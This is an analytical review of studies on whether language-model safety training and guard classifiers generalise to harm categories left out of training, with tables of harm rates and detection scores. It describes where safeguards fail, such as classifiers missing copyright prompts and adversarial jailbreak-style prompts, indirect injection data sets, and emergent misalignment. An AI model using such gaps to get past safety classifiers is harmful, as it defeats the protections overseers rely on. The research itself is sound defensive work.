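Members of a protein superfamily probably descend from a common ancestor, and researchers can compare their sequences as a second measure of distance. Hazard lists have no such basis, because committees and lawyers draw them up for their own purposes. A split at the second level of one list may therefore be much harder than a split at the second level of another, or even than the next split in the same list.

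Better categories wouldn't solve the whole problem. Chemical elements are as natural as any category, yet most of the tests that left one out were still easy. The evaluator has to measure how close the remaining training data are to the test prompts, whether the categories are natural or chosen by people.

The averages are also less informative for harms. Medical researchers can recruit 30 patients from a larger population and use the results to estimate how a model will do on the next patient. Nobody drew the 12 AILuminate hazards at random from a population of hazards, so their average doesn't estimate performance on a thirteenth in the same sense. People who want to misuse a model will also look for the requests it handles worst. Rabinowicz and Rosset's theorems assume that new cases follow the same overall distribution as the old ones, and the two researchers leave situations where this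 assumption fails to further research.

Unlike protein researchers, evaluators can redraw the categories. With 60 subcategories, they could train a model on 10, rank the other 50 by similarity to the closest training subcategory, and test on five bands of 10, as Sariyildiz and colleagues did with images. To measure the exclusion gap, they would compare this model with a second one trained on all 60. This takes two training runs instead of 61 and shows how performance falls as similarity decreases, but the result depends on which 10 subcategories they choose for the first model.

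## Do models refuse kinds of harm that their safety training left out?

Language models refuse many harmful requests from categories left out of their safety training, though usually fewer than if they had trained on those categories. In the most detailed experiment, models trained only on harassment improved on chemical and biological requests by 60 to 78% as much as models trained on many harms. The amount of improvement that carries over depends on the training category and how much it differs from the test category.

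### Circuit breakers trained on one category

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. A circuit breaker changes a model's internal activations on harmful text rather than teaching it to refuse. Training pushes these activations away from their original values until the old and new activations point in unrelated directions, while keeping the activations on harmless text where they were. When a model trained this way begins a harmful answer, it tends to break off or produce nonsense. Averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, the trained version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 3.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.1% for the original.

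To see how far this protection extends, Zou and colleagues split their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on every category. Each model did well on its own category. Models trained on broad categories, such as "illegal activities", did better on the other categories than models trained on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. The researchers concluded that protection against a category of harm depends largely on how close the training data are to it.

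This test trains on one of six coarse categories at a time and leaves out the other five. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through ordinary refusal training, so none of the categories was really new to it. A broad category may also have provided more varied examples, or just more of them.

Zou and colleagues ran the same experiment on Mistral-7B, which had no earlier refusal training, and found that the protection still held fairly well when the category changed. This counts against the idea that Llama's earlier refusal training produced the transfer.

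### Five hundred examples of one kind of harm

Del Pinal and colleagues started from a helpful-only Mistral-7B, so their models learned to refuse from the experiment's own data. They trained the broad models on 500 safety examples from many categories, and the narrow models on 500 examples about either harassment or illegal acts.

The researchers wrote every safety example in four versions, each following a different "constitution" of ten principles:

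- The consequentialist constitution judges acts by their results.
- The deontological one forbids certain acts whatever the results.
- The virtuous one, drawn from Aristotle, asks the model to act with reason, honesty and justice.
- The subordinate one tells the model to serve goals that humans set.

The researchers made each training answer from the helpful-only model's answer to a harmful prompt. In each of three rounds, a larger model, Hermes 3, criticised the answer based on the constitution and rewrote it. When asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, all four versions decline to help, but the consequentialist one warns of damage to the team, while the deontological one appeals to the co-worker's dignity and rights.

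The researchers trained 12 models, one for each combination of four constitutions and three kinds of safety data. Each model answered 240 HarmBench prompts five times, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. The table gives harm rates in per cent for the two categories that the researchers had screened out of the narrow training data. The recovered share is calculated with the narrow model as the model trained without the category and the broad model as the fully trained one.

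| Constitution | Chemical and biological: broad | Harassment only | Recovered share | Misinformation: broad | Illegal acts only | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 13.8 | 31.9 | 0.78 | 5.2 | 24.4 | 0.78 |
| Deontological | 7.6 | 36.7 | 0.68 | 3.0 | 15.2 | 0.86 |
| Subordinate | 10.5 | 44.3 | 0.61 | 24.1 | 28.9 | 0.93 |
| Virtuous | 8.6 | 44.3 | 0.60 | 4.1 | 13.3 | 0.89 |

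Before safety training, the harm rates were 97.6% for chemical and biological requests and 90.7% for misinformation, so every narrow model improved greatly on a harm it hadn't trained on. The harassment models still answered about a third or more of the chemical and biological requests harmfully, which is too high for a released product.

The recovered share needs to be read alongside the harm rates. For misinformation, the subordinate model has both the highest share, 0.93, and the highest harm rate, 28.9%. Its narrow version kept nearly all of the improvement from broad training, but that improvement was fairly small.

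The ranking of the constitutions also changes. Over all 240 prompts, the virtuous model was the safest of the broad models, with a harm rate of 4.4%. Among the models trained on harassment, the consequentialist one was the safest, at 18.5%, compared with 22.0% for the virtuous one. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore argue that developers should compare training methods on harms left out of training as well as those included in it.

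Some of these differences are uncertain because there are only 42 chemical and biological prompts, and the significance tests treat the five answers to each as independent. If a model usually answers the same prompt in the same way, the 210 answers give little more information than 42 independent ones would, and a harm rate near 40% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The smallest improvement over the untrained model was 53 points, which is far too large to be chance. The 12-point difference between the best and worst harassment models is less certain.

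### From near harms to distant ones

Del Pinal and colleagues also give results for HarmBench's other categories. Averaging the four constitutions gives these harm rates, in per cent, and recovered shares:

| Test category (prompts) | Untrained | Broad | Harassment only | Illegal acts only | Share, harassment | Share, illegal acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment (21) | 85.7 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
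| General harm (18) | 95.6 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Illegal activities (53) | 93.2 | 6.7 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Misinformation (54) | 90.7 | 9.1 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Cybercrime (52) | 89.2 | 12.4 | 32.5 | 15.4 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Chemical and biological (42) | 97.6 | 10.1 | 39.3 | 9.0 | 0.67 | 1.01 |

For the harassment models, the share falls steadily down the table. General harm, which includes discrimination and glorifying violence, seems close to harassment, while hacking and chemistry seem far from it. Zou and colleagues described this pattern in models whose activations were redirected, and it also appears in these models, which learned to refuse.

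The harassment models' results are less reliable on the other categories than on chemical and biological requests, because the researchers screened the harassment data only for chemical and biological content. Training on a harassment prompt about spreading false rumours, for example, also teaches a model something about misinformation. Without such overlaps, the fall from 0.97 to 0.67 might be steeper at first and flatter later.

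The table omits HarmBench's copyright category, which Del Pinal and colleagues dropped because even their broad models did quite badly on it. They suspect that their training prompts contained few good examples, or that some of the constitutions barely cover copying. Larger models with full safety training also did badly, so copyright may be a hard category. But if the shortage of examples was the cause, a few hundred refusals on other subjects weren't enough to teach a model not to reproduce protected text. The guard model that Islam and Surdeanu trained without copyright violations also did badly on copyright.

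### Is "illegal" just a wider category?

The narrow models, trained on illegal acts, had harm rates of 4.8 to 14.3% on chemical and biological requests, and the broad models had rates of 7.6 to 13.8%. The recovered shares ranged from 0.96 to 1.06, and three of the four narrow models did slightly better than their broad counterparts. If these results are taken at face value, the models needed no examples of weapons to learn to refuse these requests.

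The result doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Del Pinal and colleagues screened the illegal data for misinformation but not for chemical or biological content, so the models may have trained on requests about drugs, explosives or poisons. The request to buy party drugs, which the researchers count as chemical or biological, shows how easily the categories overlap. That request may come from a separate set of 100 prompts rather than the 42 in the table, but both sets could use the same broad definition of a chemical threat.

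Overlap probably isn't the whole explanation, because the data on illegal acts also transferred well to misinformation, where the judges had found no overlap. The models may also have learned, roughly, to refuse whatever the law forbids. That would explain why the models trained on illegal acts recovered 0.96 or more on the three categories that consist mostly of crimes, but 0.86 to 0.94 on the three that include many legal acts. One of the training answers, about stealing from a shop, begins by calling the theft "illegal and unwise", a reason that applies equally to a nerve agent.

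"Illegal" could therefore be wider than "harassment" because it covers more topics, such as theft, drugs and fraud, or because it gives the model a reason for refusing that applies to more requests. The number of examples can't explain the difference, since every model had 500 safety examples. An evaluator could test the two explanations by training a model on 500 prompts about theft alone. If it refused chemical requests as often as the models trained on all illegal acts, the reason for refusing would matter more than the variety of topics. Variety would be the more likely cause if it refused them no more often than the harassment models did.

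Zou and colleagues had also found that illegal activities transferred well, using a different method and model. But both groups tested on HarmBench, so an unusual definition of "illegal" in HarmBench could explain why their results agree.

### Rare categories in ordinary safety training

Developers rarely leave out a harm on purpose. More often, they collect thousands of examples of some harms and only a handful of others. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* shows the effect of this imbalance, using training data in which hate, harassment and violence together make up 27.4% of the prompts and child sexual abuse makes up 0.9%. The researchers started with three open models that other developers had modified to remove their built-in refusals.

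Seven of the 11 categories each account for less than 5% of the training prompts. Together they make up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. These are the shares of test prompts that the trained models answered harmfully:

| Categories | Standard preference training | Staged training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% of training prompts | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| 5% or more | 16.5% | 4.4% |
| 5% or more, without "other" | 13.8% | 2.3% |

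The last row is calculated from the rates for the separate categories. It gives a fairer comparison because "other" is a catch-all group, and the models answered 51.8% of its prompts harmfully after standard training.

Models were thus about twice as likely to give a harmful answer in a rare category. Even there they had improved a lot, since the untrained versions answered between 73 and 94% of prompts harmfully, depending on the model and the benchmark. The researchers didn't break the untrained rates down by category, so we can't calculate a recovered share. They also didn't leave any category out entirely, so a rare category may have benefited from training on the other harms, from its own few examples, or from both.

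A single category's harm rate is hard to predict from how rare the category is in the training data. After standard training, the models gave no harmful answers about child sexual abuse, the rarest category, although the data contained fewer than a hundred examples of it. Illegal activity was one of the most common categories, at 26.1% of training prompts, yet its harm rate of 21.6% was nearly as high as the 24.2% for malware, which made up only 2.1% of prompts. The starting models may be part of the reason, because removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily erase everything its original safety training taught, and a few examples may be enough to restore it.

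Staged training uses the same examples but moves from easy to hard ones, and after each stage it updates the reference model against which the next stage measures progress. It seems to have made the models safer in general, with no special advantage for harms that had less coverage in training. The researchers point out that the harm rate fell more in the rare categories (by 22.2 percentage points) than in the common ones (by 12.1), but it also started higher in the rare categories. The proportional reductions were almost equal, at 75% and 73%, and when the "other" category is excluded, the reduction in the common categories was larger, at 84%.

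It cut the harm rate in the rare categories to a quarter of its former level without any new examples. A large exclusion gap can therefore result from the training method as well as the training data, and a gap measured with one training method may not hold for another.

### Single concepts in an image generator

An evaluator can leave out as little as a single concept, such as heroin or a zombie. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested an image generator on harmful concepts that were missing from its training. Their data set has 810 concepts in ten categories, and they trained on seven: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking images and propaganda. The system also receives a description of the user, including the categories to block for that person, and a small added module uses it to steer the image.

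The trained system produced unsafe images 35.2% of the time on unseen concepts, compared with 85.5% for the original generator, and 12.4% of the time on familiar concepts. If we assume that training on the unseen concepts would also have lowered their rate to 12.4%, the recovered share is (85.5 − 35.2)/(85.5 − 12.4) = 0.69. That assumption may be wrong, because the unseen concepts could be harder or easier than the familiar ones.

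A share of 0.69 is surprisingly low for such a fine split. Categories contain about 81 concepts on average, so for an unseen concept from a trained category, training would have included dozens of others from the same category. The system also has an advantage that a chatbot wouldn't, because the user's description names the forbidden categories. Lei and colleagues tested how much this matters with a version that received only the lists of banned and allowed categories. That version cut the rate of unsafe images from 78.5% to 29.4%, close to the full system's 26.6%. With only personal details, such as age and religion, the rate was 51.2%.

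One possible explanation is that generalising is harder with images. A language model can decline any request in much the same words, but an image generator has to keep a particular thing out of the picture, so it needs to know what that thing looks like. Some unseen concepts may also have come from the three categories that the training excluded (illegal activity, intellectual property and politics), which would make the test partly a coarse one.

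### Comparing the levels

The four studies left out very different things:

| Study | What the model trained on | What was missing or rare | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | One of six categories | Five whole categories | Not calculated |
| Del Pinal and colleagues | One category | All other categories, with one screened out prompt by prompt | 0.60 to 0.93 |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | All categories, in unequal amounts | Nothing missing; seven categories rare | Can't be calculated |
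| Lei and colleagues | Many concepts in seven categories | Single concepts | About 0.69 |

The image generator doesn't have the highest share, as it should if only granularity mattered. But this is weak evidence about granularity, because the studies also differ in the model, the training method and the kind of output. In their brain-scan experiments, Kim and colleagues left out both a subcategory (zebras) and its parent (animals), but none of these four studies did the same.

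A researcher could extend Del Pinal and colleagues' procedure to do this by training one model on the broad safety data without drug offences and another on the same data without any illegal acts. The removed examples would be replaced with others so that each model still had 500. Both models would then answer the same requests about drugs. The difference between their harm rates would come mainly from the other illegal acts that stayed in the first model's training data.

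### Why refusal carries over

Part of the explanation may be that models produce different kinds of harmful answer with the same internal machinery. Orgad and colleagues looked for this machinery by giving every weight in a model a score:

score = weight × gradient of the loss on a harmful answer

The loss is high when the model assigns an answer a low probability, and the gradient describes how the loss changes as the weight changes. The score therefore estimates how setting the weight to zero would change the likelihood of the harmful answer. A strongly negative score means the answer would become less likely, so the weight contributes to producing it.

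The weights they found for malware overlapped substantially with those for physical harm, but hardly at all with those for answering trivia questions. This fits their finding that removing the weights for one kind of harm also reduces harmful answers of other kinds. They measured that reduction after disabling the model's refusals and writing the first words of the harmful answer for it, so the reduction means the model had become worse at producing harmful text, not just more reluctant to produce it.

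Shared weights would explain why circuit breakers transfer to other categories of harm. Circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues' method, disrupt the activations behind harmful output. If hate speech and malware depend on some of the same weights, disrupting one should disrupt the other.

Orgad and colleagues found that a model could still refuse after they removed the weights for harmful answers, and could still give harmful answers after they removed the weights for refusal. Two kinds of harm could therefore share the weights that produce the answers without sharing what makes a model refuse.

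The shared machinery may also be a result of safety training. Orgad and colleagues examined checkpoints from successive training stages of OLMo 3, an open model. After disabling refusal, they could impair harmful answers separately from ordinary abilities only in checkpoints from the preference-training stage onwards. They also couldn't do this in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training. The helpful-only model of Del Pinal and colleagues is also a Mistral-7B without safety training, so it probably had no separate set of harm weights for the harassment examples to act on.

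Del Pinal and colleagues favour an explanation based on character. A model learns to imitate many kinds of people as it learns to predict text, and further training brings out one of them. On this view, a model trained to refuse to help with harassment also refuses to help with weapons because the kind of person who refuses one would refuse the other.

To test this idea, they asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements about ethics, most of them far removed from harassment. This is how often three of the models agreed with statements from two schools of ethics:

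| Model | Utilitarian statements | Deontological statements |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 61% | 63% |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 84% | 32% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 35% | 96% |

The two narrow models were trained on the same 500 harassment prompts, with different answers. Training on those answers moved the models' general views in opposite directions, so the models had learned something about the reasons for refusing. The results are also evidence that narrow training doesn't just make a model avoid answering, because the two models gave a clear yes or no to most of the statements.

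The evidence for a character is weaker than it looks, though. The training answers are full of vocabulary from their constitutions, such as "inviolable dignity" and "categorical moral prohibitions", and the test statements use similar language, so a model could agree with a statement because the wording is familiar. If the harassment examples had brought out a complete character, it is also hard to see why the model would give harmful answers to 6% of harassment requests but 39% of chemical and biological ones.

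Work on the opposite problem, emergent misalignment, supports the idea that what a model learns from narrow training can be separated from the wider effects. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as giving poor medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Orgad and colleagues identified weights linked to this spread and removed them before the training. The model still learned to give the bad advice, but the behaviour spread much less. In most cases, removing weights identified with one subject also limited the spread from another. Removing the weights behind harmful answers didn't prevent the spread, so the weights linked to the spread are a different set.

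If refusal works similarly, some weights would store what the model learned about refusing harassment, and others would extend refusal to new harms. Evidence about misalignment alone can't establish this, but a researcher could run the same experiment with safety examples. They would remove the candidate weights, train the model on harassment refusals, and check whether it still refused harassment but no longer refused requests about weapons.

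Incomplete transfer could also occur because the model fails to recognise that a request is harmful. Once a model has recognised harm, refusing may work in much the same way for every topic, but recognising it depends on knowledge of the topic. A threat against a co-worker is easy to spot, but a question about a chemical may look harmless to a model that doesn't connect the substance with a weapon. Orgad and colleagues found that recognising harm and refusing it rely on largely separate weights, so either step could fail alone. An evaluator can find out which one failed by asking the model whether each left-out request it complied with is harmful. If the model answers yes, it recognised the harm but hadn't learned to refuse, and more varied refusal examples might help. If it answers no, it needs to learn about the topic.

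## Do safety classifiers recognise kinds of harm that their training left out?

Guard models can recognise some kinds of harm that were missing from their training, but not reliably. In the clearest experiment, a small guard model did as well as before on three of four left-out topics but missed more than half of the prompts on the fourth, copyright. A chatbot can fail to recognise harm or fail to refuse, but a guard model only has to recognise harm, so these tests isolate the first kind of failure. Developers of several other guard models report success on "unseen" or "emerging" harms, but most of them kept every category in the training data.

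### Four topics removed together

Islam and Surdeanu's guard model, LEG (lightweight explainable guardrail), has 86 million parameters in the version used here. It labels each prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words that make a prompt unsafe. The four topics that Islam and Surdeanu left out of training come from WildGuardMix, a data set that Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) describe in *WildGuard*.

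The share of harmful prompts that the model caught can be calculated from its F1 scores. The test prompts in these topics all appear to be unsafe. If so, there can be no false alarms, precision is 1, and the share caught is F1/(2 − F1). This assumption is probably right, because applying the formula to the numbers of test prompts in *WildGuard* gives almost exactly a whole number of caught prompts for every topic.

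| Topic | Test prompts | F1, topic in training | F1, topic left out | Caught, in training | Caught, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 31 | 87.3 | 62.2 | 24 | 14 |
| Disinformation | 44 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 43 | 43 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 60 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 49 | 48 |
| Violence and physical harm | 40 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 39 | 40 |

The model missed 17 of the 31 copyright prompts when copyright was left out of its training. The share it caught fell 32 points, from 77% to 45%, while F1 fell 25 points. Islam and Surdeanu nonetheless describe the copyright score as "still reasonable" for an unseen topic.

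The other three results changed by at most one prompt, but these test sets are small. If we treat the two models' answers as independent, the standard error of the difference for fraud is about 7 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a real drop of 10 points. The copyright drop of 32 points is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

A model that labelled everything unsafe would score 100 on all four topics. Islam and Surdeanu tested for false alarms, but on models trained on every topic.

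### Does the model rely on topic words?

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG has learned general signs of unsafe behaviour rather than topic words. The results for disinformation, fraud and violence are evidence against the simplest kind of memorisation, because a model that recognised fraud only by words that appear only in the fraud prompts would have failed when those prompts were left out of training.

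But different topics share words. "Fake" can signal fraud or disinformation, and "steal" can signal fraud or hacking. So a model could pass a test on the left-out topic by reacting to words it learned from the remaining topics, without having learned much about harm in general.

LEG depends heavily on individual words. In another experiment, Islam and Surdeanu hid the three words in each prompt that the model had marked most confidently as unsafe. The F1 score on WildGuardMix fell from 87.1 to 77.0. For a version trained and tested on AEGIS 2.0, another safety data set, it fell from 86.5 to 40.4. They present these drops as evidence that the marked words influence the decision, and the evidence is convincing. The training method also encourages reliance on individual words, because it penalises a mistake more heavily when the words in a prompt usually occur in prompts with the same label.

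A more cautious conclusion is that the cues LEG uses for three of the topics, whether words or meanings, also occur in other topics. Islam and Surdeanu measured vocabulary overlap between whole data sets, but the relevant overlap here is between each left-out topic and the topics kept in training.

The model's F1 for marking words fell by less than three points for disinformation and fraud, and stayed the same for violence. For copyright, it fell from 47.7 to 40.4, a much smaller drop than in classifying whole prompts. A lower threshold for "unsafe" might therefore recover some of the missed copyright prompts. On ToxicChat, a data set of real user prompts, changing the threshold alone raised one LEG model's F1 from 67 to 75.

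### What stayed in training

*WildGuard* groups 13 topics under four broader headings and adds a group for other harms. By chance, the four topics that Islam and Surdeanu removed each fall under a different heading. The table gives the number of synthetic harmful training items, some of which repeat a prompt with a different response.

| Heading | Topic left out | Items removed | Items left under the heading | Remaining topics |
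|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Copyright violations | 1,771 | 5,600 | Private information about people, sensitive information about organisations |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information | 4,084 | 1,482 | Material harm caused by misinformation |
| Malicious uses | Fraud and illegal activities | 2,280 | 5,832 | Cyberattacks, unethical or unsafe acts, mental health crises |
| Harmful language | Violence and physical harm | 2,901 | 11,519 | Discrimination, hate speech, sexual content |

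Every left-out topic therefore had related topics in training. The disinformation result is the least surprising, because the misinformation topic that stayed in training is so similar. A request for an article with false claims about a medicine could belong to either topic.

Copyright also had sibling topics in training, with more than three times as many items as copyright itself, but they don't seem to have helped much. *WildGuard* lists both copyright and requests for someone's home address under privacy, but asking for a home address has little in common with asking for the full text of a novel. In practice, nothing in training was closely related to copyright. The number of items removed doesn't explain the result either, since copyright was the smallest of the four topics.

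The copyright test may also have been unusually hard. *WildGuard* includes plain requests and adversarial ones, which are disguised with tactics taken from real jailbreaks. Of the 31 copyright test prompts, 22 (71%) are adversarial, compared with 50 to 55% for the other three topics. Only 15% of the copyright training data is adversarial.

Harmless training prompts could have added to the difficulty. Rao and colleagues included some that resemble harmful ones, such as a student asking whether they can write a sequel to a favourite book. The topic labels apply to unsafe prompts, so Islam and Surdeanu probably removed the harmful copyright prompts and kept the harmless ones. As with HaloGuard's matched pairs, keeping only the harmless prompts would make the exclusion gap too large.

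For violence and fraud, the error may go the other way. The topic counts cover only synthetic prompts, but the training data also contain 3,074 harmful prompts from real users and human annotators. One of them asks the model to imagine a movie star it would kill without getting caught. The group for other harms has another 7,653 items. If Islam and Surdeanu removed only items with the four topic labels, some requests about violence and fraud probably stayed in the training data.

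### What a coarse split would settle

A coarse split would remove a whole heading, which for misinformation means 5,566 items instead of 4,084. If LEG still caught about 43 of the 44 disinformation prompts, the sibling topic couldn't explain its success. If it caught only 20, the original result would mainly show that LEG can extend what it learned about one kind of misinformation to another.

For copyright, the evaluator would also remove the two privacy topics. If the model still caught about 14 of the 31 prompts, those topics had not helped it, and we could learn little from *WildGuard*'s grouping about what helps a classifier. If it caught fewer, the topics had helped a little.

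The evaluator would have to leave out one heading at a time, because removing all four would leave only the other harms and the prompts without a topic. Harmful language accounts for 14,420 items, a third of the synthetic harmful data, so leaving it out would require a size-matched control.

The original experiment removed four topics together, a total of 11,036 items, or about a quarter of the synthetic harmful data. Some of the loss on copyright could come from the missing fraud prompts, for example, since the fraud topic includes illegal activities and may cover piracy. Training a model with only copyright removed from its data would show how much.

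These experiments can measure an exclusion gap but not a recovered share, because LEG's encoder can't label prompts until someone trains it to. Guard models built from chatbots don't have this limitation, because the original chatbot can already attempt to label prompts.

### Guard models that read a policy

Some guard models receive a written policy along with each prompt, so the user can add a category by describing it there, without further training. For these models, an "unseen" category may be missing from the training data, the policy, or both.

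| | Policy names copyright | Policy omits copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in training | Ordinary use | Tests whether the model notices a familiar harm that the policy doesn't mention |
| Copyright left out of training | Tests whether a description can replace training examples | Tests whether the model notices a harm with neither examples nor a description |

Evaluators must also decide which answer is correct in the last column. If the policy prohibits only violence, a guard model that allows a request to download Netflix shows without paying is following its instructions. This is a failure to generalise only if the instructions also require the model to report other harms.

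*SafeVision* (2025) tests whether an image guard model can recognise new categories of harm from a description instead of training examples. The eight test categories (alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults) were absent from the model's training data. The model received a policy and four examples in text form. It performed about as well as two general models, including GPT-4o, and much better than two specialised guard models.

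These categories are narrow, so the result also depends on what stayed in the training data. Cocaine would be an easy test if the data included images of other drugs. And if a general model like GPT-4o can apply a new policy without this training, the guard model may simply have kept an ability that its base model already had. *SafeVision* mainly argues that its training avoids damaging this ability, and the result supports that more modest claim.

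In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model to reason about a policy before giving its verdict. They started with a general chatbot with 7 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct verdicts and for following the required format. They used about 10,000 training examples from six data sets and a policy with 18 categories.

The test of "emerging" categories used the *WildGuard* test set, which was kept out of training. The data set was therefore new, but no category of harm was removed from training, and many of the test set's topics are common in other safety data.

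| Guard model | F1, all prompts | F1, adversarial prompts | F1, plain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.772 | 0.609 | 0.872 |
| RSafe, usual policy | 0.772 | 0.668 | 0.845 |
| RSafe, given the test set's categories | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.899 |

With its usual policy, RSafe matched Llama Guard 3 overall, doing better on adversarial prompts and worse on plain ones. Giving RSafe the test set's own categories raised its F1 by about 0.05, a useful gain without extra training. But the categories may have helped mostly by clarifying what counts as unsafe in this test set.

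The same mismatch affects the comparison with other models. Zheng and colleagues note that ShieldGemma, which scored 0.482, was trained on only four categories. They give the example of a request about living secretly in an abandoned lodge, which none of the four covers. ShieldGemma's errors on such prompts reflect its narrow policy as well as any weakness in generalising.

A new data set can be difficult even when its harms are familiar. Mo and colleagues held out two data sources when testing guard models on GuardZoo. After the same training, Qwen3Guard-8B had an unsafe F1 of 91.3 on familiar sources and 36.9 on the new ones. Part of this drop may be because harmful prompts are rare in ToxicChat, one of the two new sources. But the drop is larger than LEG's on copyright, so a low score on a new data set is poor evidence about new categories.

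*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) compares guard models that reason before answering with ones that give only a label, using the same base model and training data. An evaluator could adapt this design to test whether reasoning helps with a left-out category. They could remove copyright from both training sets, then test each model with and without a description of copyright. This would separate the effects of reasoning, training examples and the policy description.

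### A category missing from the list

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, ask whether a guard model can detect that a harm falls outside its policy. Their model judges text and images using a taxonomy of 11 categories and 28 subcategories included in its instructions. During training, they randomly deleted categories from this taxonomy. If the correct category was still there, the model had to select it. Otherwise, it had to report that no category fitted and suggest a name for the missing one.

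They deleted half of the categories from each benchmark's list and measured how well models distinguished harms in the remaining categories from harms outside them.

| Model | F1 across seven test sets |
|---|---|
| ProGuard-7B | 57 to 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32 to 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 to 43 |

The two general models tended to assign a harmful prompt to one of the remaining categories even when none fit. ProGuard did better on every test set, though its scores are modest. If half of the harmful prompts fall outside the shortened list, a model that always answered "outside" would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%, assuming the score treats "outside" as the class to detect. Reports of the F1 score should therefore include the share of prompts that fall outside the list.

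"Unseen" here means missing from the stated policy. Yu and colleagues sometimes deleted "copyright" from the policy's list, but they kept the copyright examples in the training data. The model was therefore trained on copyright violations, often together with the category's name, and when the name was missing, it was rewarded for suggesting a similar one. The test measures whether the model can compare a prompt with a list, which is useful for finding gaps in a policy. It doesn't show whether the model would recognise a harm it had never trained on.

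A fine split of the training data makes it easier for a model to recognise the harm left out, but a fine split of the list in this test makes it harder to notice that a category is missing. Suppose the evaluator deletes "system intrusion" from the list but keeps its sibling, "malicious software and hacking tools". A request to break into a server almost fits the sibling, so the model may well choose it. Deleting the whole cybersecurity category removes this near match.

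### A domain that arrives later

Mo and colleagues built RouteGuard, which uses five small guard models, called experts, for different domains. A router sends each prompt to the relevant experts, or to none if the prompt seems safe. Some domains are broader than others. The physical harm expert covers five of GuardZoo's 15 categories, while the agent safety expert covers one.

They introduced the five domains one at a time to imitate the arrival of new threats. Each time, they trained an expert on the new domain, left the existing experts unchanged and updated the router with 20% of the data from all available domains. For comparison, they fine-tuned single guard models on each domain in turn. These models became worse at identifying specific categories after the updates, while RouteGuard preserved its performance better.

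Mo and colleagues test whether they can add a domain to RouteGuard without damaging what the system already does. By the time RouteGuard has to handle a new domain, its router and one of its experts have both trained on that domain. Mo and colleagues could have run a coarse exclusion test by also measuring, just before they added each new expert, whether the system flagged prompts from that expert's domain.

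RouteGuard would probably do badly on such a test. Mo and colleagues train each expert to answer "none" when a prompt is unsafe only in some other expert's domain, so an expert that worked as intended would also answer "none" to a new kind of harm. This division of work makes RouteGuard easier to extend but may also limit the kind of generalisation that LEG showed on fraud and violence.

### Comparing the levels

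| Study | What was missing | Level | What the model received instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and Surdeanu | Training examples of four topics | Fine, with siblings left in training | Nothing |
| *SafeVision* | Training examples of eight categories | Fine | A policy and four text examples |
| Zheng and colleagues | One data set | No category removed | In one version, the test set's categories |
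| Yu and colleagues | Half of the categories in the policy | Depends on the benchmark's list | Training examples of the missing categories |
| Mo and colleagues | A whole domain, until its expert was trained | Coarse | Training examples of the new domain |

Only the first two studies tested guard models on harms missing from their training data, and both used narrow categories, so none of the five shows how a guard model handles a broad category of harm that it wasn't trained on. Del Pinal and colleagues did leave out broad categories in their refusal experiments, but a small classifier may not generalise as well as a chatbot with 7 billion parameters.

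An evaluator could use WildGuardMix to compare the two levels directly by training LEG once on everything, 13 times with one topic left out and four times with one heading left out. These 18 runs are practical for a model of this size, even with a few size-matched controls added. The evaluator could also try more than one coarse grouping for copyright, which *WildGuard* places with privacy and Mo and colleagues place with cyberattacks and sensitive information. If leaving out cyberattacks lowered the copyright score more than leaving out private information did, the second grouping would better reflect what the classifier had learned.

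## How can one tell that success on a left-out category has another cause?

A model can do well on a left-out category without having learned a general notion of harm. The test prompts may come from the same source as the training prompts or use the same words. The model may have been exposed to the harm before its safety training, or it may refuse too much. An evaluator can check for each of these, although earlier exposure is hard to rule out.

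### Prompts from the same source

A classifier can learn to recognise the style of a data set, and splitting the data by category doesn't prevent this. If an evaluator leaves the fraud prompts out of training but keeps the other harmful ones, the classifier may flag the fraud prompts just because they're written in the same style.

Fomin's experiment with familiar and new sources combined 18 data sets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts were plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in material such as e-mails (indirect injection), and attempts to extract a secret password. Fomin ran every prompt through a language model and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations.

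The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for activations from four models, first in ordinary cross-validation and then with one whole data set left out at a time:

| Model | Cross-validation | Data set left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The classifiers scored almost perfectly in cross-validation but about 8 to 17 points lower on new data sets. The cross-validation results also didn't predict where they would fail. On InjecAgent, a data set of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks when it used Llama's activations but none when it used those of the smaller Qwen model.

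Six of the data sets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier that recognised one of these sources would get the label right. A separate classifier identified the correct data set for 96.6% of prompts, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

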